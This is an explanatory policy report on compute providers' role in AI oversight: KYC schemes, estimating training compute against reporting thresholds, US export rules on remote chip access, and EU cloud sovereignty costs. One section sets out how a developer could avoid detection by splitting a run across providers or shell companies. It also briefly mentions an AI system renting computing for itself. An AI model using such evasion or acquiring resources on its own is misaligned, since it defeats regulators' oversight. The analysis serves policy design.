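The ministry can itself ask for the missing facts: the number and type of chips, any export conditions, who can change the chips' firmware, and how many spares the host keeps. Spares matter because large clusters break down often. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 Nvidia chips, it recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Faulty chips or chip memory caused many of them. If a host lost 5% of its chips a year and could not replace any, it would have about 90% left after two years. The ministry could probably still finish training its model on those, though more slowly, if the engineers had planned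 for a shrinking cluster.

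## What a provider can know about its customers' AI work

The health ministry wants its provider to see as little of its work as possible, but advocates of regulating advanced AI would like providers to see more. A company could train a very powerful model without telling any authority, but if it rents the chips, the provider has to bill it and so knows how much it rented.

### Four roles for compute providers

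*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposes that governments use the companies that supply computing for AI as intermediaries between themselves and AI developers. Governments often depend on developers' reports about themselves, and developers have growing reasons not to be fully open. The proposal gives the provider four roles.

| Role | What the provider does | Example | What it needs to see |
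|---|---|---|---|
| Securer | Protects models and data from theft and attack | Stops thieves from copying model weights | Its own systems |
| Record keeper | Keeps high-level records of usage | Stores each customer's total computing use | Billing data |
| Verifier | Checks who customers are and some facts about their work | Confirms that a training run passed a reporting threshold | Identity documents and usage data, sometimes more |
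| Enforcer | Limits or stops a customer's access | Refuses chips to a developer without a required licence | Evidence that the customer broke a rule |

Airlines already do similar work for governments by keeping passenger records, checking identities and refusing to let some people board. The comparison is fair for identity checks but weaker for verification, because an airline can X-ray a suitcase, while a provider that opened a customer's files might break a promise it made when selling the service.

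Heim and colleagues want to limit the scheme to customers with very large workloads, costing tens of millions of dollars or more. They would include AI companies that own their data centres, because such a company could otherwise avoid the scheme by not counting itself as a customer.

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) had already described the identity checks and record keeping in more detail. Egan and Heim want the US government to require compute providers to establish who their customers are, as banks must. The government would set a threshold in total computing operations and revise it as training became more efficient. Providers would keep records on customers above the threshold, look for fraud, and report any customer that fit an official high-risk profile. The checks might also stop an AI system from renting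 computing for itself, because every customer would have to be a real legal entity.

Egan and Heim oppose a complete ban on renting computing power to Chinese companies. They expect a ban to take business from American providers and push China towards its own chips. They also think renting gives a government more control than selling chips, because a provider can monitor how much a customer uses and shut off access at any time, while an exported chip can't be recalled.

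### What usage records reveal

To bill customers, a provider needs to know who is paying, which chips they used and for how long. It also collects technical data, such as how busy its machines are, to keep them running. Heim and colleagues conclude that this information is probably enough to work out what type of job a customer is running and how much computing it has used.

A provider can often tell whether a customer is training a large model or serving a finished one to the public without opening a file. Training usually keeps thousands of chips busy at a steady rate for weeks, and the chips constantly exchange results. A model that serves the public gets many small requests from outside, and its workload rises and falls with its users' daily routines.

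A provider can't tell from these records what data the customer used or whether anyone tested the model for dangerous abilities. It would need access to the customer's code and data. A customer could also disguise a training run by adding pauses or pointless traffic. Heim and colleagues say more research is needed on how to resist such tricks.

If the ministry trained its diagnostic model on 64 of Bidder B's chips for two weeks, B would see 21,504 chip-hours on the bill and could infer that a health ministry had trained a fairly small model. It would not see that the model reads X-rays. Customer-held keys and confidential computing would barely change what B could infer, because B has to allocate and power the chips whatever runs on them.

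### Counting to 10²⁶ operations

President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI set a reporting threshold of 10²⁶ operations for training a model. A provider can use the chip-hours it bills a customer to estimate how close the customer is to that threshold. An NVIDIA H100 can perform roughly 10¹⁵ operations per second in a format often used for training. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data, so this estimate assumes that the run achieves 40% of that speed.

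Chip-seconds needed = 10²⁶ ÷ (10¹⁵ × 0.4) = 2.5 × 10¹¹

Chip-hours needed = 2.5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 3,600 ≈ 69.4 million

With 30,000 chips, this takes about 2,315 hours, or 96 days. The ministry's two-week run uses about 3 × 10²² operations, less than 1/3,000 of the threshold.

The weakest part of the estimate is the assumption that the chips ran at 40% of their top speed. At 30%, the same bill would represent 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and at 50% it would represent 1.25 × 10²⁶. A provider that measures how busy its chips are can narrow this range. A regulator that sees only the bills should assume the customer used the chips efficiently, or it will miss some runs that exceeded the threshold.

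The developer could avoid detection much more easily by dividing the work among providers. If it rents 10,000 chips from each of three providers for the same 96 days, each provider counts about 23.1 million chip-hours and 3.3 × 10²⁵ operations. That is a third of the threshold, so none of them would have anything to report, even with perfect records.

Training one model in three places at once is awkward because the chips have to exchange results over long distances, but the developer could use the providers one after another. It could rent 30,000 chips from the first for 32 days, copy the partly trained model to the second, and later move it to the third. The copy might be several times as large as the finished weights, but sending it over a fast connection would still take only hours.

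A regulator could lower the threshold, but a developer could respond by using ten providers, and each reduction would cover more ordinary customers. Having one office add up the reports would be better. Egan and Heim want providers to work with each other and with the government against evasion, and they ask for official guidance on how competitors can share information without breaking antitrust law.

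Adding up the three accounts works only if the office can tell that they belong to one developer. If the developer rents through three shell companies, the providers have to trace who owns them, just as an auditor has to trace Bidder C's shareholders. The total will also be too low if one of the providers is in a country that does not take part.

### What the law requires so far

The US Commerce Department proposed a version of this scheme in January 2024. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) would have required American infrastructure providers to identify their foreign customers and report any that trained large models with capabilities useful for malicious cyber activity. According to *Compute Monitoring* (Lu, 2025), each report would include the customer's name, address, source of payment, and email and IP addresses.

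The proposal rested on two executive orders. President Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025 but did not revoke the other, which he had signed in January 2021. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI laws, lists the rule as proposed but not enacted, and the Commerce Department does not appear to have issued a final version.

Since 2009, the Commerce Department has held that providing computing over a network is not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A Chinese company could therefore rent chips that it was not allowed to buy. The Remote Access Security Act would let the department regulate such rentals. The House passed it by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to CM Trade Law's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act* (2026).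 The Senate had still not voted on it at the end of July, when Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) gave it a meaningful chance of becoming law, perhaps as part of the yearly defence bill.

The House and Senate versions of the bill differ in which services they cover. The Senate version covers only infrastructure services, so a company could avoid it by training on a platform service, where the provider manages more of the software. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief on the bill from the think tank IAPS, recommends adding platform services. The House version appears to cover finished software too, which could let the department control access to AI models as well as chips.

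The department then acted without waiting for the Senate. Its interim rule, which took effect on 19 November 2026, regulates the chips rather than the rental. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows that a data centre will use them to supply significant computing to companies with their headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centres must investigate their customers' direct and indirect owners. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that online shops use to suggest products.

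Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies the trillions of operations a chip performs per second by the number of bits in each number it processes. A chip that performs 1,000 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers scores 1,000 × 16 = 16,000, so the threshold is equivalent to 750 such chips.

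That is a much stricter limit than 10²⁶ operations, which 750 chips would take more than ten years to reach at 40% of their top speed. It is also based on how many chips the customer can use, so the provider can apply it when it signs the contract. Splitting the example run among three providers would not help a Chinese developer, because each would supply 10,000 chips, over 13 times the limit. To stay within the limit, the developer would have to spread the run over at least 40 sites. The rule also counts linked data centres together if they share work as one system, but the operators of 40 unrelated sites might not know that they had the same customer.

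The rule has two large gaps as a way to oversee AI in general. It covers exports and transfers abroad, so it doesn't seem to apply to a Chinese company that rents chips in Virginia. It also doesn't require a report when a French or Canadian company trains an extremely powerful model, because its purpose is to deny computing power to particular countries.

The EU's AI Act sets a general threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and it requires the model's developer to notify the European Commission. Each of the three cloud providers in the example would see more than three times that many operations, but the Act does not require them to report it. The Commission would have to rely on the developer's honesty or find out in some other way.

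### How hidden rentals became public

Reuters reported in August 2024 that a procurement document showed Shenzhen University had paid 200,000 yuan, about $28,000, through an intermediary for an AWS account with access to NVIDIA's restricted A100 and H100 chips. Amazon said it complied with American law, which did not forbid such rentals at the time.

No threshold based on total computing would have caught this purchase. At an assumed price of $4 per chip-hour, the university could buy about 7,000 chip-hours, one ten-thousandth of the run in the example. An identity check might have revealed the rental, but only if Amazon had asked the intermediary who would use the account. The purchase was probably too small to matter much for China's AI development, but it is evidence that providers may not know who their real customers are.

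The case of Megaspeed International involves far more money. This Singapore company sells computing to Chinese companies from data centres in Southeast Asia, and is suspected of diverting advanced NVIDIA chips to China, according to Tang (2026), in *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI*. Reuters reviewed internal Megaspeed records that covered 110 contracts and $13.3 billion of transactions. The records showed links to the Chinese companies Alibaba and Inspur, according to The News International's *Megaspeed’s $13 billion Nvidia deals expose links to Alibaba and Inspur* (2026).

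On 3 December, Malaysiakini's *Data centre giant cuts ties with Megaspeed's M'sian unit amid Nvidia controversy* (2026) reported that the data centre company DayOne had dropped Megaspeed's Malaysian unit, Speedmatrix, after the US put the unit on a trade blacklist. A landlord in DayOne's position may know only who its tenant is and how much electricity the tenant's machines use. The tenant knows who rents the computing but may have good commercial reasons not to tell the landlord.

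In both cases, the important facts came from documents that journalists found, not from a provider's report, so known cases are a poor guide to how common such rentals are. IAPS cites reports that China may be renting the equivalent of 670,000 H100s, which would add about 60% to its advanced AI computing. If that is roughly right, Shenzhen University's account was a tiny part of the total rented.

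### Confidentiality against oversight

A provider that cannot see its customers' work scores well on the ministry's test for compelled access, but it would score poorly with a regulator who wants to know whether a customer is training a dangerous model. The two criteria conflict seriously over content, such as training data or the results of safety tests, but hardly at all over total usage, which the provider needs for billing anyway.

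Lu argues that the US Constitution sets roughly the same limit. Americans generally lose their protection against searches of information they voluntarily give a company, such as the phone numbers they dial. Lu thinks the same may be true of computing totals. But a customer who encrypts its data or uses confidential computing has taken clear steps to keep the content private, so forcing the provider to reveal it could be an unconstitutional search.

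Lu also thinks a court might treat a provider as a government agent if it monitored customers only because officials wanted it to. Constitutional limits on searches would then apply to the provider. Checks it already made for billing or fraud would be less likely to raise this problem, since the provider would have its own reasons for them.

Lu's other objection concerns free speech. Courts have sometimes treated computer code as expression, so an order to write a decryption tool could force a company to say something it does not believe. Apple made a similar argument in 2016, when the FBI wanted it to help unlock a terrorist's phone, but the government withdrew before a court settled the question. This makes the objection more speculative than Lu's argument about searches. An official could also reply that the law already requires companies to write software they dislike, such as software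 that calculates taxes.

The 2024 proposal would have required providers to flag models based on what the models might be able to do, but it gave no method for judging this. Usage totals don't show what a model can do, so a cautious provider might have felt obliged to look inside its customers' systems. A rule based only on totals would avoid most of Lu's objections, and Heim and colleagues designed their basic scheme to use information that providers largely have already. Under such a rule, however, a regulator would learn that someone had trained a large model but not whether it was dangerous.

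Attested summaries might provide more information without exposing the content. A small program in the chip's protected area would count the operations and sign the total, and the regulator would check the signature as the ministry does in ordinary attestation. A more ambitious version could confirm that the developer had run a required safety test, without showing anyone the model. Heim and colleagues think confidential computing could support such proofs after more research.

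Since the attacks of 2025, such a signature proves little if it comes from a developer that owns its data centre, because the developer would have physical access to the chips and a motive to lie. Attested summaries are more believable for rented chips, because the total can be checked independently against the provider's bill. A summary doesn't cover what the developer did elsewhere, so the regulator would still have to collect one from each of the three providers in the example.

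Lu's objections would help the health ministry less than they would help an American company. The Supreme Court's 1990 ruling makes it doubtful that the protection against searches covers data a foreign ministry keeps abroad. Bidder B's American parent could still make the free speech argument on its own behalf, but the ministry could not control whether it did.

### Whose government receives the records

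Under the 2024 proposal, Bidder B's parent would have reported its foreign customers to the US government, but not American customers with identical workloads. Heim and colleagues suggest covering domestic customers too, which would be fairer and more useful for safety. They admit that such oversight could make it harder for American providers to sell to foreign public bodies.

Usage totals can be sensitive even without content, because a foreign government could learn from them that a defence ministry had begun a large training project, how fast the project was expanding and when it stopped. Once a provider has collected the records, officials with no interest in AI safety may also be able to demand them. The ministry should ask each bidder what usage records it keeps, how long it keeps them, and which authorities receive them without a specific order.

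In June 2026, two members of Congress introduced the Cloud Security Act, which would let providers report to the Commerce Department any suspected misuse by foreign adversaries, according to IANS's *US Lawmakers Target China AI Loophole with Cloud Security Act* (2026). Suspicion is a low standard, and a customer could find it hard to challenge a report it never saw, although a health ministry in an allied country is unlikely to be the subject of one.

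Egan and Heim count the power to shut off access at any time as an advantage of cloud computing, but the same power worries the ministry. It could stop a reckless developer, but it could also cut off a hospital caught up in a trade dispute. A good scheme would therefore need a published legal basis, a way to appeal and, for public services, enough notice to move their work elsewhere.

The order that led Anthropic to switch off two models in June 2026 had few of these features. According to IAPS, the Commerce Secretary's letter relied on controls meant for military and intelligence users. It required a licence before Anthropic transferred the models to any foreign national, but it was unclear whether using a model over the internet counted as a transfer. Anthropic evidently assumed it did. Other companies facing heavy penalties would probably also read an unclear order broadly, so a customer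 can lose access to more than the order requires.

Choosing Bidder A would keep the ministry's records out of routine American reporting, but American rules could still affect the service if A uses American chips. Suppose A also rents 2,000 H100s to the European branch of a Chinese company. Under the November rule, A has 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get an American licence for that rental or face future export restrictions. If A failed, the ministry would be training its model with a host that might be unable to buy new chips. The ministry should therefore ask A who its other large customers are, though A may refuse because it has promised them the same confidentiality the ministry wants.

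## Economic estimates and the dispute over nationality

The health ministry could lose its supply of new chips because of Bidder A's choice of customers, even though A has no foreign owner. Governments and companies still argue far more about providers' owners than about their customers, and both sides cite very large sums.

### What each side argues

ITIF objects that many policymakers equate local ownership with trustworthiness. It argues that data security depends mainly on technical and physical controls, so a rule based on ownership can exclude a well-defended service and admit a weak one. It adds that excluding global providers may make a country less secure, because these providers compare attacks elsewhere with activity on local networks. Published criteria about conduct also have a practical advantage, since a company can work towards meeting them but cannot easily change its home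 country.

CCIA's European arm attacked CADA on the day the Commission proposed it. In its statement, *Discriminatory EU Cloud and AI Development Act Risks Severe Market Fragmentation* (Peters, 2026), the group predicts 27 different sets of national barriers and asks for "verifiable technical security criteria" instead. It also says that no major technology-producing country, including the EU, could meet the conditions for associated status. This is probably right if the conditions are read literally, since the EU imposes sanctions too.

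CCIA's claim that no international provider could satisfy the framework is exaggerated. The European Commission counts 59 providers headquartered outside the EU that could qualify for level 1 or 2, and says non-European services could still meet 90% of the public sector's needs. The 90% figure depends on a lenient reading of level 2. On a strict reading, it would be closer to 70%, the share of uses the Commission expects to need only level 1.

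Some European companies also oppose ownership rules. Vodafone (2022), the telecoms company, called the demand for "immunity from non-EU law" vague, likely to conflict with EU principles and world trade rules, and unsuited to what European customers want.

French ministers have been among the most determined supporters. In September 2022, Bruno Le Maire, then economy minister, said France might eventually need a mandatory standard for companies with very sensitive data, to "protect our industrial sovereignty and protect our independence". The quotation appears in *The Economic Impacts of the Proposed EUCS Exclusionary Requirements*, a 2023 study by Bauer and Lamprecht, who oppose such rules. The Centre for European Reform (2023), a think tank, listed France, Italy and Spain among the governments that wanted the highest EU certificate to require immunity from foreign law.

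Supporters argue that a contract cannot release a company from the law that binds its parent, and that years of good conduct do not bind a future government. They also see dependence itself as a risk, because a foreign government could use the threat of a cut-off without carrying it out. In the Commission's consultation on CADA, several European companies asked for enforceable criteria on EU ownership, immunity from foreign law and the ability to operate alone. According to the European Commission, the Council called in December 2025 for common criteria to address the reach of foreign laws in highly critical uses.

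Public buyers seem less divided than the companies. Among the public authorities that answered the consultation, 77% supported a sovereignty criterion and 69% also wanted the EU to reduce the risks by cooperating with other countries. Among business associations and trade unions, the figures were 23% and 70%. These percentages cover only those who chose to reply.

Half of ITIF's criteria grade the provider's home government, so ITIF does not ignore nationality as completely as its rhetoric suggests. A complaint from Chinese companies shows why ITIF needs those criteria. The China Chamber of Commerce to the EU objects that planned EU cybersecurity rules would judge suppliers by country of origin rather than technical risk, which is nearly CCIA's argument. KPMG estimated for the chamber that the rules would cost €367.8 billion over five years, according to ICTbusiness' *China Warns Tougher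 Regulation Would Cost Europe €370 Billion*.

ITIF could answer that Chinese courts do not restrain the state as American courts do. That is a good answer, but it makes the law of the provider's home country decisive, and the remaining dispute is whether an ally's law is good enough. A provider's nationality shows which government can give it orders, but not how well it patches its servers. Buyers can therefore use ownership to judge the risk that a government will compel access to data or cut off service, and use audits and tests to judge security.

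### How a certificate came to cost €610 billion

ITIF cites an estimate by the European Centre for International Political Economy, a Brussels think tank, that sovereignty rules in the EUCS would cost EU countries $31 billion to $659 billion in annual output within two years. Bauer and Lamprecht's original figures are €29 billion to €610 billion, or 0.2% to 3.9% of the EU's output. CCIA Europe paid for the study, which concerns an August 2023 draft whose sovereignty clauses never took effect.

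Bauer and Lamprecht used a standard trade model from the Global Trade Analysis Project at Purdue University. It represents 65 industries and what they buy from one another across countries. They blocked imports of cloud services in the model, which then recalculated prices and output until supply matched demand again. The estimated effect is the difference between the modelled economy before and after that change.

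Cloud computing is not one of the 65 industries, so Bauer and Lamprecht had to decide what share of the EU's imports of information and communication services to assign to it. American statistics record only $2.2 billion of cloud exports to the EU in 2022. Bauer and Lamprecht reasonably thought this far too low for a European market worth $44 billion, and settled on a share of 43%. But their method treats the output of a hyperscaler's data centre in Frankfurt as an import, although the building, the servers and many of the staff are in Germany.

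The wide range comes from three guesses about how much of the economy the rule would cover.

| | Broad | Medium | Narrow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government services covered | 100% | 88% | 44% |
| Health care covered | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| Finance covered | 100% | 80% | 13% |
| Manufacturing that relies on intellectual property covered | 100% | 17% | 10% |
| Foreign cloud sales to replace (€ billion) | 27.7 | 19 | 9.6 |
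| Yearly loss after two years (€ billion) | 610 | 317 | 29 |
| Yearly loss after five years (€ billion) | 572 | 555 | 537 |

In all three cases, the study assumes that European providers replace none of the lost services in the first two years, while capacity elsewhere grows by 20% a year. It also assumes that after five years they have filled the original gap but grown no further. Even that is optimistic for the broad ban, because European providers had sales of about €5.3 billion in 2022, on the study's figures, and would have to grow more than sixfold. For the narrow ban, they would have to grow 2.8 times, which is close to the 2.7 times they managed between 2017 and 2022, so it is hard to see why they would replace nothing in the first two years.

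The five-year results are harder to believe. The narrow ban displaces about a third as much foreign cloud computing as the broad one but costs 94% as much. In each case, €475 billion of the loss is missed EU growth, even though the narrow ban would leave 90% of most manufacturing free to buy foreign services. Everything else in the calculation, including growth in the sectors left alone, accounts for a difference of only about €35 billion between the two bans. The country tables in *EUCS* (Bauer and Lamprecht, 2023) have stranger results. Under the narrow ban, Luxembourg's output is 1.2% higher after two years but 3.8% lower after five.

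Bauer and Lamprecht advise readers "not to take the estimation findings by their face value" but to use them as a guide to the direction and relative size of the effects. They also think they understated some losses, because the model leaves out investment and most innovation. The direction is plausible, since a sudden ban without substitutes would certainly hurt, but the five-year results cast doubt on the relative sizes. ITIF repeats the two-year range without Bauer and Lamprecht's warning.

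### The Commission's costs and benefits

The Commission's impact assessment of CADA covers the ten years from 2027 and discounts future sums by 3% a year. The ranges in its tables add up to costs of about €2.5 billion to €7.1 billion and benefits of €31 billion to €94 billion. Most of the benefits have little to do with who owns a provider.

| Source of benefit | € billion over ten years |
|---|---|
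| Shared public computing capacity and joint purchasing | 19–49 |
| Faster permits for data centres | 8–27 |
| More open-source software in public bodies | 2–12 |
| One audit accepted in every member state | 2–5 |
| Everything else | Under 1 |

Of the estimated benefits, only the savings on audits and a few million euros for buyers come from the assurance levels. ITIF also wants audits to count across borders. The Commission describes the benefit of protection from foreign governments but does not quantify it. The large surplus it estimates therefore supports joint purchasing and faster permits, but hardly supports ownership rules.

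The biggest cost uncertainty is porting, which means adapting an application to run on another provider's cloud. The Commission puts the maximum at €86.3 billion, if 6,400 public bodies moved every application that needed level 2 or above. It considers a smaller move more plausible, covering all level 4 applications and about half of those at level 3. That would bring forward €3 billion to €15 billion of spending.

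The Commission mentions this sum in a note but leaves it out of its cost table, arguing that authorities would spend the money anyway when they renewed their contracts. This is nearly right for ministries that already planned to move, since spending €10 billion three years early costs only about €0.8 billion at a 3% discount rate. But a ministry that would otherwise have renewed with its present provider would have had nothing to port, so its whole porting cost is a cost of CADA. Including the range would raise total costs to between €5.5 billion and €22 billion, still below the total benefits but above the savings on audits.

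The Regulatory Scrutiny Board had found in its second opinion that the benefits appeared over-estimated. It said arbitrary assumptions, including the extra price of sovereign services and the market share European providers would gain, seemed to drive the results. The Commission then revised its price analysis and replaced its figure for the market share gain with a qualitative description.

Its cost table also omits retaliation. Bauer and Lamprecht suggest that the United States could respond to ownership rules with a 25% tariff on at least €11 billion of European goods. If trade stayed the same, the duties would come to about €2.8 billion a year, so one year's duties could offset much of what providers save on audits in a decade.

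CCIA fears further costs for banks and energy companies because one article of CADA reaches beyond the public sector. The Commission says this article requires such companies to consider cloud dependence in risk assessments they already make. This is far cheaper than switching providers, though the assessment might lead some companies to switch.

### Market share and what European providers can offer

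According to Bauer and Lamprecht, European providers' sales grew by about 167% between 2017 and 2022, but their home market became roughly five times as large, so their share of it fell by about half. Copenhagen Economics' *Cloud sector Brief* (2026) cites an estimate by Synergy Research Group, a market intelligence firm, that the share has since been stable at around 15%. European providers must therefore have grown about as fast as the market since 2022.

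The Commission attributes the American lead partly to an early, large-scale start and partly to public contracts, such as the Central Intelligence Agency's $600 million contract with AWS in 2013. Supporters of European preference can fairly say that Washington helped its own providers too. That is an argument for industrial policy, but it has no bearing on whether Bidder A would keep patient records safe. Market concentration does affect security, because a single government could disrupt most of the market by giving orders to three companies.

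The Commission wants European providers' share of the cloud market to reach 30% by 2035, according to Agence Europe's *European Commission wants European providers of cloud services to double market share*. Ownership rules could contribute only a little, since levels 3 and 4 would cover about a tenth of public sector uses.

For ordinary work, European services may already be good enough. The Commission compared three European providers with the three hyperscalers and found broadly equivalent services for computing, storage, networking and running packaged applications. It also found credible alternatives to American office software. The public administrations it interviewed used about 20 cloud services on average, a small part of what a hyperscaler sells, so a town hall could probably switch without losing much that it uses.

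That comparison has no category for training AI models, so the health ministry would have to do its own comparison. It could run the same short training job with each bidder, compare the time and the bill, and ask how many chips would be available for the full run. The Commission also estimates that 226 providers based in the EU could reach level 3, but that count doesn't measure their combined computing capacity.

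Bauer and Lamprecht's main example of switching is France's Health Data Hub, a national platform for health data. By their account, France cancelled the original 2019 award to Microsoft, no alternative was running four years later, and none was likely before the end of 2025. This is a useful warning for a health ministry with a similar project, but weak support for a timetable covering a whole continent. Bauer and Lamprecht nonetheless chose their five-year horizon partly because of it. Evidence from an organisation that had completed a move would be far more useful, particularly on what it paid before and after, which features it lost and how much staff time the move took.

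### How likely a cut-off would have to be

Neither study puts a value on avoiding a cut-off, which is one of the main reasons for having ownership rules. A rough calculation shows how much depends on it. If at most one cut-off happens in ten years, moving is worthwhile when the chance of it exceeds this figure:

Break-even chance = cost of moving ÷ damage avoided

The table uses the Commission's range of €3 billion to €15 billion for porting, and three guesses at the damage.

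| Damage avoided | Break-even chance over ten years if moving costs €3 billion | If it costs €15 billion |
|---|---|---|
| €2 billion | Never worthwhile | Never worthwhile |
| €61 billion | 5% | 25% |
| €610 billion | 0.5% | 2.5% |

The lowest guess is the damage from the fire in South Korea's state data centre, about $260 million, multiplied by nine because the EU has roughly nine times as many people. The highest is €610 billion, Bauer and Lamprecht's estimate of the loss from a broad ban. A complete American cut-off would have much the same effect as that ban, since Europe would lose foreign cloud services before it could replace them. Anyone who accepts the €610 billion as a reason not to exclude American providers should therefore accept it as a measure of what Europe risks by depending on them.

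Moving only the most sensitive public services would prevent a fraction of that loss, assumed to be a tenth in the middle row. The fire is probably too mild a comparison, because it affected one data centre and nobody wanted the outage to last. A government that ordered a cut-off might keep it in place until it got what it wanted. If the damage would be €61 billion, moving the services is not worthwhile at a 1% chance of a cut-off over the decade, but it is at 10% if porting costs are near the low end. The known cut-offs are too few and too varied to show which probability is more accurate.

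Switching providers can also add risk. Suppose a cut-off and an ordinary failure would do equal damage. If switching removes a 5% chance of a cut-off but adds a 6% chance of failure because the new provider is less competent, the ministry is worse off even before counting the cost of the switch.

A cheaper precaution would also weaken the case for moving the main service. If a tested copy with an unrelated provider already prevented 80% of the €61 billion loss, moving the main service could save only the other €12 billion, and the break-even chance at the lower cost would rise from 5% to about 25%. The copy would help only with cut-offs, because it would not stop a foreign court or intelligence agency from demanding records held in the main service.
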